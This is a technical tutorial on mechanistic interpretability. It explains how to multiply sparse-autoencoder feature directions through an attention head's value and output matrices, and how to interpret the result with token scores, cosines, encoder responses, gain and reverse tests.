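# Passing dictionary features through an attention head's value and output matrices

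## What an attention head moves, and what a dictionary feature is

Current chatbots use language models called transformers, neural networks that treat a text as a row of positions and use attention heads to move information between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activity. In one test of what a single head does with a piece of information, they take a direction whose meaning they think they know, multiply it by two of the head's weight matrices, and check whether the result has a meaning that fits their hypothesis about the head.

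The test needs some well-established linear algebra and a set of directions with known meanings, though those meanings are less certain than the algebra.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, has one column of numbers for each vocabulary token, and the model starts with the matching column at each position. Each layer in a stack then reads the vector at a position, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress this additive structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and a higher score makes that token more probable as the next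 one.

A model with no layers would have only the product $W_U W_E$. Its only input is the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Using earlier words requires moving information between positions, which only the attention layers do. The other layers, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one position at a time.

The model's components add their outputs to the residual stream, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So if something in the stream represents "Monday", it would be a direction, a particular mixture of all the coordinates, and there is no reason to expect it to line up with any single one.

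### Where a head looks and what it carries

The residual stream at position $j$ is a column vector $x_j$ of length $d_\text{model}$. An attention head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$, each with $d_\text{head}$ rows and $d_\text{model}$ columns. Its output matrix $W_O$ has $d_\text{model}$ rows and $d_\text{head}$ columns. The head dimension $d_\text{head}$ is much smaller than $d_\text{model}$.

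The query and key matrices make up the QK circuit, the part of the head that decides which positions it attends to. For a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$ the circuit yields the score

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j,$$

leaving aside a constant scaling and the treatment of position, which varies between models. A softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights with a sum of one, converts the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$. Positions after $i$ get zero weight, since the model must not look at the tokens that it has to predict.

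The rest of the computation takes three steps. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every source position, mixes these vectors into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the mixture by the output matrix. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$\text{output at } i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, or $W_{OV}$. The formula separates two operations that the usual attention code combines. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each position, and the OV matrix transforms the vector at that position. If two later positions attend equally to the same source, they receive the same vector from it. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so one can study each head separately.

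A head as a whole is not a linear function, because the attention weights themselves depend on the vectors $x$ and come out of a softmax. Elhage and colleagues get round this with a thought experiment. Run the model once on a text and record the attention weights, then run it again with the recorded weights held in place. In the second run the output of the head is linear in its inputs. If $x_j$ is a sum of a part $a$ that stands for "Monday", a part $b$ that stands for a capital letter, and a remainder $c$, then

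$$W_{OV}\,x_j = W_{OV}\,a + W_{OV}\,b + W_{OV}\,c,$$

and one can follow the Monday part through the head without knowing anything about the remainder. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, rely on the same fact when they divide a head's output among the positions it came from. MLP layers allow no such shortcut, since a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices.

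The split shows how the head's output on a given text was produced, but not what the head would have output without "Monday", because removing $a$ from $x_j$ would also change the scores and therefore the attention weights.

Normalisation adds a smaller complication. Before a head reads the stream, most models rescale the vector at each position to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. Elhage and colleagues show that all of this can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices except the division by the vector's size, which is one number per position. If that number and the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is again exactly linear in the stream.

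### A narrow passage

As a toy example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the head has only one, with $W_V = (1\;\;0\;\;0)$ and $W_O = (0\;\;2\;\;0)^\top$. The OV matrix then maps $(p, q, r)^\top$ to $(0, 2p, 0)^\top$. The head reads the first coordinate, writes double its value into the second, and discards the rest of its input. A real head passes everything it moves through a value vector of $d_\text{head}$ numbers, so the rank of its OV matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, cannot exceed $d_\text{head}$.

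Pythia-1.4B, a mid-sized model from a public research suite, has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The head dimension is usually $d_\text{head} = d_\text{model}/h$ for $h$ heads per layer (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025), which gives 128 here. Each OV matrix in this model has about 4.2 million entries but a rank of at most 128. At least 1,920 of the stream's 2,048 dimensions therefore contribute nothing to what a head writes, if the axes are chosen to suit that head.

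In this sense, a head ignores most of its input, but a typical direction still produces some output. A direction picked at random has on average one sixteenth of its squared length inside the 128 dimensions that the head can read, so a little of it nearly always gets through. A non-zero output is therefore not evidence of anything. It is more interesting to find out which directions lie mostly inside those dimensions and what the head turns them into.

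Some newer models share matrices between heads. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of open models, the 2B model has eight heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values. The two heads in each pair therefore have the same value matrix and read from the same subspace of at most 256 dimensions. They can still attend to different positions and write different outputs.

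### More features than dimensions

To send "Monday" through a head, we first have to find its direction. If a model gave every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of 2,048 dimensions would have room for only 2,048 concepts, which seems too few for a model that can write about almost anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. (A feature here is some property of the input that the network represents; the paper discusses several definitions without settling on one.) This causes interference, because an active feature's vector has a small component along the directions of other features, which makes them look slightly active as well. Interference stays low if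 features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, since few of them are then active together.

Their experiment used networks so small that the true features were known in advance. Each network had to compress a list of feature values $z$ into a shorter list $h = Wz$ and then reconstruct the original as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, the network began to store extra features in directions that overlapped, but a version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

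So superposition does occur, at least in toy models, but it is less certain in large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesised cause of neurons that respond to unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the residual stream at any position is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for doing so. It takes in an activation vector $x$ from the language model and has to rebuild it from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as

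$$f(x) = \sigma(W_\text{enc}\,x + b_\text{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_\text{dec}\,f(x) + b_\text{dec}.$$

The encoder produces a list $f(x)$ with many more entries than $x$ has, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries. The penalty makes the problem solvable, because without it there would be endless ways to write $x$ as a sum of so many directions.

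Each entry in the dictionary is a dictionary feature. Its decoder vector $d_k$ is the $k$-th column of $W_\text{dec}$, which training holds at length one, so that $f_k(x)$ alone says how strongly the feature is present. With $\varepsilon_j$ for whatever the SAE fails to rebuild at position $j$, the stream there is

$$x_j = b_\text{dec} + \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, d_k + \varepsilon_j.$$

When attention is fixed, each term in this sum contributes separately to the head's output. An active feature contributes the vector $W_{OV}\,d_k$, scaled by the feature's strength and by the attention weight. The scaling depends on the text, but the vector depends only on the learned weights, so it can be computed without running the model. The head also carries the leftover $\varepsilon_j$, which the dictionary does not explain.

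These dictionaries have grown quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, ranging from about 16,000 features to about a million. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did the same for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can often download the dictionary they need to test a head.

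### Decoder vectors and encoder vectors

Every dictionary feature also has a second direction, its encoder vector $e_k$, which is the $k$-th row of $W_\text{enc}$ written as a column. The feature's activation depends on the dot product $e_k^\top x$ plus a bias. A small example shows why $e_k$ differs from the decoder vector $d_k$. Two features in a plane have the decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)^\top$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)^\top$. If the SAE used $d_1$ to detect the first feature, an input consisting only of the second would give a false reading of 0.6. The vector $e_1 = (1, -0.75)^\top$ avoids this because its dot product with $d_1$ is still 1, while its dot product with $d_2$ is 0.

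In trained SAEs, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors also point in different directions. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 strings (binary data encoded as text) whose decoder vectors were similar but whose encoder vectors were less so. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In his account, the encoder detects a feature while limiting interference from similar features, and the decoder approximates the direction the model uses for that feature.

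A feature's decoder vector is what the residual stream contains when the feature is present, so this is the vector to pass through the head's OV matrix. Encoder vectors are then used to check whether later features would respond to the head's output.

### Labels are guesses

An SAE returns numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Following a rubric, Bricken and colleagues' rater formed an interpretation from these passages and from the tokens whose scores the feature raises, then graded how confident, consistent and specific the interpretation was. Kissane and colleagues judged 30 random features from SAEs on the attention outputs of each layer of GPT-2 Small, and found between 60 and 97 per cent of them interpretable, depending on the layer. They add that the samples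 are small and that human judgment may be flawed. Automatic scoring may not help much either if the finding in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) holds up, because a random network has learned no concepts for a label to describe correctly.

It is also unclear what the labels refer to. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts a model might really use, and they report no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE. By the time of Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team behind both Gemma releases had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, though it continued to publish them.

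Dictionaries are still useful, but their feature labels can be wrong, which affects how to interpret a failed test. A feature labeled "Monday" might actually respond to any weekday at the start of a date, or to the first item in a cycle. If a head turns that feature into something unexpected, the label or the hypothesis about the head may be wrong.

Suppose a feature's direction is correctly labeled "Monday". A head that copies whatever it attends to should turn that direction into one that also means "Monday". A successor head should turn it into one that means "Tuesday", since *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found that such heads raise the score of "Tuesday" when they read "Monday". A head that deals with closing brackets should produce a vector that has little to do with weekdays. The multiplication always returns some vector, so the question is whether that vector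 has a meaning that a person could have predicted before looking.

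## How to pass a feature through a head's value and output matrices

The test needs the model's weights and one or two dictionaries, but no text. The steps are:

1. Choose a dictionary trained on the vectors that the head reads.
2. Take the feature's decoder vector $d$.
3. Apply the fixed weights of the normalisation layer in front of the head.
4. Multiply by $W_V$, then by $W_O$.
5. Choose a readout, which is a way of interpreting the vector that comes out.
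6. Compare the reading with a prediction written down before step 4.

The multiplication itself is trivial for a computer. Most of the mistakes happen in the steps around it.

### Choosing the dictionary and the direction

A head in layer 13 reads the residual stream after layer 12, so an SAE trained on the stream at that point is the obvious choice. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) pair features and heads this way, projecting features from the stream after one layer onto the query and key matrices of the next.

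He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for training dictionaries on the word embeddings and the output of each attention and MLP layer, instead of on each point in the residual stream. If each point in the stream has its own dictionary, a layer's input and output have unrelated lists of features, and someone has to work out which output feature corresponds to "Monday" in the input. The stream in front of a head is the sum of the embeddings and the earlier layers' outputs, so any active feature from their dictionaries can serve as the input to the test.

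The drawback of this layout is that it can produce duplicate features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used it on GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They found several features for the letter "M", written by different layers, that mostly acted through the same head on one text. Testing just one of these features would understate what the head does with an "M".

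A dictionary can also cover only part of what a head reads. Gould and colleagues studied a successor head in Pythia-1.4B with an SAE trained on the output of the first MLP layer. Eleven more layers add to the residual stream before the head reads it. The test still shows what the head does with features from the first MLP layer, but not how it treats features that the later layers build.

The decoder vector goes in because it is what an active feature adds to the stream. To see what happens if one sends the encoder vector instead, take the two overlapping features from the previous section, with $d_1 = (1, 0)^\top$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)^\top$. The encoder vector of the first is

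$$e_1 = (1, -0.75)^\top = 1.5625\,d_1 - 0.9375\,d_2.$$

Sending $e_1$ through a head would test a mixture of the first feature and the negative of the second. If the head maps the first feature to zero and copies the second, it would return $-0.9375\,d_2$, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head suppresses the second feature in response to the first.

### Normalisation and the two multiplications

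Let $s_j$ be the size by which the normalisation layer divides the stream vector $x_j$, and let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the layer's learned numbers, one per coordinate. The head's value matrix then receives $\Gamma x_j / s_j$. Only $s_j$ depends on the text, so the test applies $\Gamma$ and sets $s_j$ aside:

$$y = W_O W_V\, \Gamma\, d.$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so in models that use it, one does the same to $d$. Omitting $\Gamma$ can give a wrong answer, because $\Gamma$ scales the coordinates by different amounts and so changes the vector's direction. Some interpretability software multiplies $\Gamma$ into $W_V$ when it loads a model, and applying $\Gamma$ again would count it twice. From here on, $W_V$ includes $\Gamma$.

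It is cheapest to compute $W_V d$ first, which has only $d_\text{head}$ coordinates, and then multiply by $W_O$. One might be tempted to stop halfway and look for meaning in the coordinates of $W_V d$, but those coordinates are arbitrary. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the change in the output matrix. In column notation,

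$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V.$$

The head behaves exactly as before, although every value vector has different coordinates.

Value vectors can still be interpreted using a dictionary trained on value vectors from the same model. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the mixed value vectors of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, before the output matrix acts on them. Each feature's encoder vector therefore splits into one slice per head. The dot product of a head's slice with $W_V d$ gives the output feature's response to the input feature through that head, without using $W_O$. The decoder vector splits in the same way, and Kissane and colleagues use the length of each slice as a rough measure of how strongly the head writes the feature.

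Many papers write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for example, defines the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$. Transposing each matrix and swapping the order converts between the conventions. Using the wrong convention raises no error, because the OV matrix is square in both. But multiplying a column vector by a row-convention OV matrix applies the head in reverse, mapping the directions it writes to onto the directions it reads from.

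### From one feature to a table of weights

Now suppose there is also a dictionary on the output side, trained on what the attention layer writes. Its feature $m$ has encoder vector $e_m$ and a bias $b_m$, and the feature's activation at position $i$ depends on $e_m^\top(\text{attention output at } i) + b_m$. If we write out the attention output and the stream as the sums from the previous section, and keep only the terms for input feature $k$ and a single head, we get

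$$\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\, f_k(x_j)}{s_j}\;\; e_m^\top W_O W_V\, d_k .$$

The fraction changes with the text because it contains the attention weight, the strength of the input feature and the size of the stream. The product after the fraction is the feature-to-feature weight from $k$ to $m$ through the head, and it depends only on trained weights. Researchers multiply the fraction back in when they trace features on real text. He and colleagues derive the sum for dictionaries on attention outputs, and Ge and colleagues treat the weight as a connection between two features that stays the same across inputs.

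To get all the weights at once, put the input decoder vectors side by side as the columns of $D_\text{in}$ and stack the output encoder vectors as the rows of $E_\text{out}$. Then

$$F = E_\text{out}\, W_O W_V\, D_\text{in},$$

and the entry in row $m$ and column $k$ is the weight from input feature $k$ to output feature $m$. A column shows everything that one input feature does through the head, and a row shows everything that can drive one output feature.

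With 16,000 features on each side, the table for a single head has 256 million weights. But in a model the size of Pythia-1.4B, a head's value and output matrices contain only about 520,000 numbers in total, and the rank of $F$ can't exceed 128. The weights therefore can't all be independent. Many are side effects of passing so many features through so few dimensions, so a large weight should be compared with a chance baseline before anyone interprets it.

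### A head small enough to check by hand

Take a stream with four dimensions and four features, $e_1$ to $e_4$, one along each axis. They are perpendicular and have length one, so each feature's encoder vector can equal its decoder vector and one symbol serves for both. Call them "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "capital letter". The head has two dimensions. Its value matrix keeps the first two coordinates, and its output matrix writes them to the second and third:

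$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad
W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad
W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The head turns Monday into Tuesday and Tuesday into Wednesday, and it discards the other two features.

Now suppose the SAE never learned to separate "Monday" from "capital letter", perhaps because they so often occur together. It has a single feature for both, with decoder vector $(0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)^\top$. This vector has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with "capital letter", so a researcher labels the feature "capital letter". The table shows what the head does with this feature and with the true features.

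| Input | Output | Cosine with "Tuesday" | Response of the "Tuesday" encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $e_1$ | $e_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, $e_2$ | $e_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wednesday, $e_3$ | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Capital letter, $e_4$ | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| $0.6\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_4$ | $0.6\,e_2$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixed feature's output has a cosine of 1 with "Tuesday", even though the head discards the capital-letter part and transforms only the Monday part. Someone who looked only at the cosine would wrongly conclude that this head turns capital letters into Tuesday. The same happens with much less Monday in the mixture, as with the input $(0.1, 0, 0, 0.995)^\top$, which is almost pure "capital letter" but whose output also has a cosine of 1 with "Tuesday".

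The gain, which is the length of the vector after the OV matrix divided by its length before, is a warning sign here. It is 0.6, against 1 for "Monday". Whether 0.6 is low depends on the head's gain for other directions. For a unit vector in a random direction, the average squared gain is the sum of the squared entries of the OV matrix divided by $d_\text{model}$. This is $2/4$ here, so a typical gain is $\sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.71$, and the head shrinks the mixed feature more than it shrinks a typical random direction.

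The head doesn't turn capital letters into "Tuesday", because the control input $e_4$, which has the same label but no "Monday" in it, gives zero. Random inputs are a useful control for the cosine. Everything this head writes lies in the plane of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so even a random input produces an output whose absolute cosine with "Tuesday" averages 0.64. The numbers are less extreme in a real model, but any head writes into a small subspace, and features in that subspace will look similar to whatever the head produces.

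To show that a head does something particular with a "Monday" feature, one has to compare that feature with others from the same dictionary as well as with random vectors. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) compared real residual-stream vectors with a random vector in the first layer of a small transformer, and found that the OV circuit acted more like a copier on the real ones. A "Monday" feature may therefore do better than random vectors only because the head handles real features differently from noise.

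### Four readouts

**Token scores.** The most direct readout applies the fixed weights of the final normalisation to the head's output, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no second dictionary, and anyone can judge whether "Tuesday" is at the top of the list. Gould and colleagues read their number features this way. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the model's predictions.

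Token scores cover only the direct path from the head to the model's final output. If later layers transform what the head wrote, the top tokens may look like nonsense even when the head behaves systematically. Evidence suggests that this problem is common. Liu and Deng projected the decoder vectors of whole dictionaries onto the unembedding and counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features qualified in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. In Gemma-2-9B, the average over all layers was about 26 per cent, with the lowest values in the middle layers. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. The Gemma average ranges from 10 per cent with strict cutoffs to 50 per cent with lenient ones, but the pattern across depth was much more stable.

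Those were the features' own directions, not head outputs, but a head in the middle of a model writes into the same stream, and its output passes through the same unembedding. An incoherent list of tokens from such a head is weak evidence against a hypothesis, but a coherent list is stronger evidence for one. When Liu and Deng removed semantic features on real text, the score of each feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.1 or less for other features of similar length.

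Taking the **cosine with later decoder vectors** shows which features' decoder vectors point most nearly the same way as the head's output. This works for heads whose effects are not visible in token scores, and a high cosine is easy to interpret as the head writing something that looks like feature $m$. But the cosine ignores size, as the four-feature example shows, and it can also be high for features that merely overlap with the right one. For the two overlapping features, an output of exactly $d_2$ still has a cosine of 0.6 with $d_1$.

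**Response of later encoders.** The feature-to-feature weight avoids both problems. The first feature's encoder vector gives zero for that output, and halving a head's output halves the response. But encoder vectors, unlike decoder vectors, need not have length one, and a feature with a long encoder vector will have large weights with almost every other feature. Comparing a weight with others in the same row is therefore safer than picking the largest number in a column. A positive weight also doesn't mean that the output feature becomes active, because that depends on its threshold and on the rest of the dictionary's input at that position.

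**Gain.** The gain measures how much of the feature gets through the head, but not what it becomes. In the four-feature example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" both have a gain of 1, so the gain would not reveal the error if a researcher wrongly predicted that the head copies "Tuesday". The gain is best used with a cosine or a list of tokens, to check whether there is enough output to be worth interpreting.

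### Running the test backwards

One can also start from an output feature and look for inputs that would produce it. The response of output feature $m$ to a vector $x$ at the source position is $e_m^\top W_O W_V x$, which we can regroup as

$$p_m^\top x, \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_m = W_V^\top W_O^\top e_m .$$

The vector $p_m$ acts as an encoder vector for the head's input. Its dot product with $x$ measures how strongly $x$ would excite feature $m$ if the head attended to it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use this construction with transcoders, SAE-like networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer through a sparse list of features. They treat $p_m$ as a feature vector and apply to it every technique that works on ordinary encoder vectors.

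The dot products of $p_m$ with all the input decoder vectors form row $m$ of the table $F$, so the reverse test uses the same numbers as the forward test, arranged differently. The reverse test checks specificity, since a forward test might show that "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" without showing that "January" and "breakfast" do too. Dunefsky and colleagues make a similar point with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text may show that the feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would have done the same.

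In the four-feature example, pulling "Tuesday" back through the transposed matrices gives $e_1$, the "Monday" feature alone. The dot product of $e_1$ with the mixed feature is 0.6, all of which comes from the "Monday" part, so the reverse test shows that the label is false. Pulling back "Monday" or "capital letter" gives zero, because no input could make this head write either of them.

A reverse test does not require an input dictionary. Multiplying $p_m$ by the transposed embedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores a de-embedding. They illustrate it on a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with no head between the embedding and the feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, mostly Polish.

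*Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) starts from a difference between two token scores, such as " she" minus " he", instead of a dictionary feature. Let $n$ be the vector with 1 in the entry for " she", $-1$ in the entry for " he" and zeros elsewhere. Then $(W_U W_O W_V)^\top n$ is the input direction that most favours " she" over " he" through the head. For a path through two heads, one multiplies by both heads' OV matrices.

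They also show how to compare two pulled-back vectors, $p$ and $q$. If an input has a dot product of 1 with $p$, its expected dot product with $q$ is

$$\frac{p^\top q}{\lVert p\rVert^2},$$

provided that inputs of a given length are equally likely to point in any direction. They call this the coupling coefficient. The cosine between $p$ and $q$ then shows how reliable the estimate is. Two vectors with a cosine of 1 but different lengths always respond together, one more strongly than the other, whereas a low cosine leaves a lot of room for the responses to differ. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so this is a guide to what to test next and not a measurement of what the model does.

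Both directions of the test hold attention fixed, so neither will show whether "Monday" also makes the head more likely to attend to its position.

### What to predict

There are four simple outcomes that a hypothesis about a head can predict.

- **Copying.** The output means the same as the input. This doesn't require the output to point in the same direction. A head that attends to the previous token may write "the previous token was Monday" into a different part of the stream. Ge and colleagues found features of this kind for the token "Web". A prediction of copying therefore has to specify which output features would count as a copy.
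- **Shifting to a related feature.** A successor head does this. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports a head that turns an object into the category it belongs to, alongside another that tends to copy.
- **Suppression.** The feature-to-feature weight is negative, or the head lowers the scores of the relevant tokens. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues traced a negative contribution from a feature for "]" to a feature that marks text inside square brackets.
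- **Being ignored.** The gain is low compared with that of other features. In a real head it will almost never be zero, so the prediction needs a limit, such as a gain in the lowest tenth of the dictionary. The cosine is useless here, because it can be high for a tiny output.

Making the prediction before looking at the results matters because, with thousands of output features, many vaguely labelled, the ten that respond most strongly will often include a few that seem to fit. A good prediction rules out most of these accidental matches. For whole tokens, Gould and colleagues counted a success only if the head, given "Monday", raised "Tuesday" more than any other day. A researcher could write a similar rule for dictionary features, specifying the expected output feature, the sign of its weight and the controls it has to beat.

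### Scales, biases and the layers in between

The formula for the feature-to-feature weight is exact for only part of a model's computation, and some of the omitted parts are easier to add back than others.

The normalisation scale $s_j$ depends on the whole stream at position $j$, so no single feature determines it. For a given text, He and colleagues compute the scale from the real input and treat it as a constant, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Without a text, one has to ignore the scale or estimate it. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate it from the ratio between the lengths of activation vectors before and after normalisation. Ignoring the scale is harmless when comparing features at the same position, since the same $s_j$ divides them all, but it matters when comparing positions, because doubling $s_j$ halves what a feature of the same strength contributes.

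Liu and Deng instead normalise each feature's decoder vector as if it were alone in the stream. They found that this largely preserved the order of the features, with a mean rank correlation of at least 0.902 between results with and without the normalisation, over 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B. However, they measured this on attention scores, not on the output of OV matrices. For OV matrices, the ranking can't change in one common case, where the model uses RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean, and all decoder vectors have length one. Normalising each vector alone then multiplies them all by practically the same number, $\sqrt{d_\text{model}}$, before the learned weights act.

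There is also good evidence that the rescaling hardly affects directions. Dunefsky and Cohan computed pulled-back vectors with and without LayerNorm and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. They also proved an upper bound on the expected angle between the two for randomly chosen vectors, which is about 2.5 degrees in a 2,048-dimensional stream. The proof covers subtracting the mean and dividing by size, but not the learned weights in $\Gamma$.

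**Bias terms.** Some models add a bias $b_V$ to each value vector and another bias to the attention layer's output. Because attention weights sum to one, the head adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ at every position, whatever the text is. A bias in the normalisation layer, if there is one, has the same effect. None of these terms carries information about a feature, so the test omits them. They must be included when calculating whether an output feature will pass its threshold.

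The dictionary's own bias, $b_\text{dec}$, causes more trouble in practice. Running the SAE's decoder with only one feature switched on gives $d_k + b_\text{dec}$. Sending this sum through the head would mix the feature with a vector that is the same for every feature and may be much longer. Liu and Deng avoid this by giving the bias a separate term in their derivation.

Gemma 2 models apply a second normalisation to the attention layer's output before adding it to the stream. Its fixed weights form another diagonal matrix, $\Gamma_\text{post}$, so the head's effective output becomes $\Gamma_\text{post} W_O W_V d$. The reverse test applies $\Gamma_\text{post}$ to the encoder vector first. The normalisation's scale is harder to handle because it depends on the combined output of all the heads in the layer. If the other heads produce large outputs at some position, this head's contribution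 there shrinks, even though its own weights and inputs are the same.

In most models, each layer runs its attention heads before its MLP, so an SAE on the residual stream at the end of the layer comes after the MLP has read the head's output and may have responded to it. The weight $e_m^\top W_O W_V d_k$ still describes the direct effect of the head's output, which bypasses the MLP, but it leaves out the MLP's response, which could strengthen, cancel or replace that direct effect.

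The cleanest solution is to read the head's output before the MLP processes it. One can do this with a dictionary on the attention layer's output or with a transcoder, whose encoder vectors read the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on inputs that had already passed through the MLP's normalisation layer, so one has to apply that layer's fixed weights to the head's output before using the transcoders' encoder vectors. They also note that Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel. In those models, the MLP never receives the output of a head in the same layer, so the problem only arises if the output dictionary is in a later layer.

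When two heads share a value matrix, as in the smallest Gemma 2 model, one has to combine each $W_O$ with the value matrix its head uses. The order of the stored weights may not make this pairing obvious. If $W_V d$ is close to zero, both heads will largely ignore the feature because they share $W_V$, so finding this in the second head does not independently confirm the result from the first.

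## Tests that feed the matrices whole tokens

Researchers were testing OV matrices with whole tokens before they had dictionaries of features. Using tokens avoids the risk that a feature's label is wrong. Some later tests instead use hidden states, the contents of the residual stream at a chosen position and layer. Several of these studies also ran the model and compared how its heads behaved with what the researchers had inferred from the weights, which gives some idea of how far such inferences can be trusted.

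### The token-to-token matrix

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head reads little besides token embeddings, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. The product

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

then describes what the head can do with any token. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the amount by which the head changes the score of token $t$ if it attends only to source token $s$. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head has a matrix of about 2.5 billion entries.

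Elhage and colleagues searched these matrices for their largest entries and found that most heads in one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. Attending to a token raised that token's score and, less strongly, the scores of similar tokens. Some copying was less literal. For example, a tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as a single token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At "R", some heads attended to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the score of "alph".

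The paper summarises a whole matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, perhaps with positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. If $\lambda$ is positive, the combination raises its own score. A random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so a large excess of positive eigenvalues suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, and inspecting the entries by hand gave the same impression.

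The calculation is smaller than it looks. $M$ has at most $d_\text{head}$ non-zero eigenvalues, and they are the same as those of the small matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. One can condense them further into the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from $-1$ to $1$. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still uses this ratio, on models as small as one layer with two heads.

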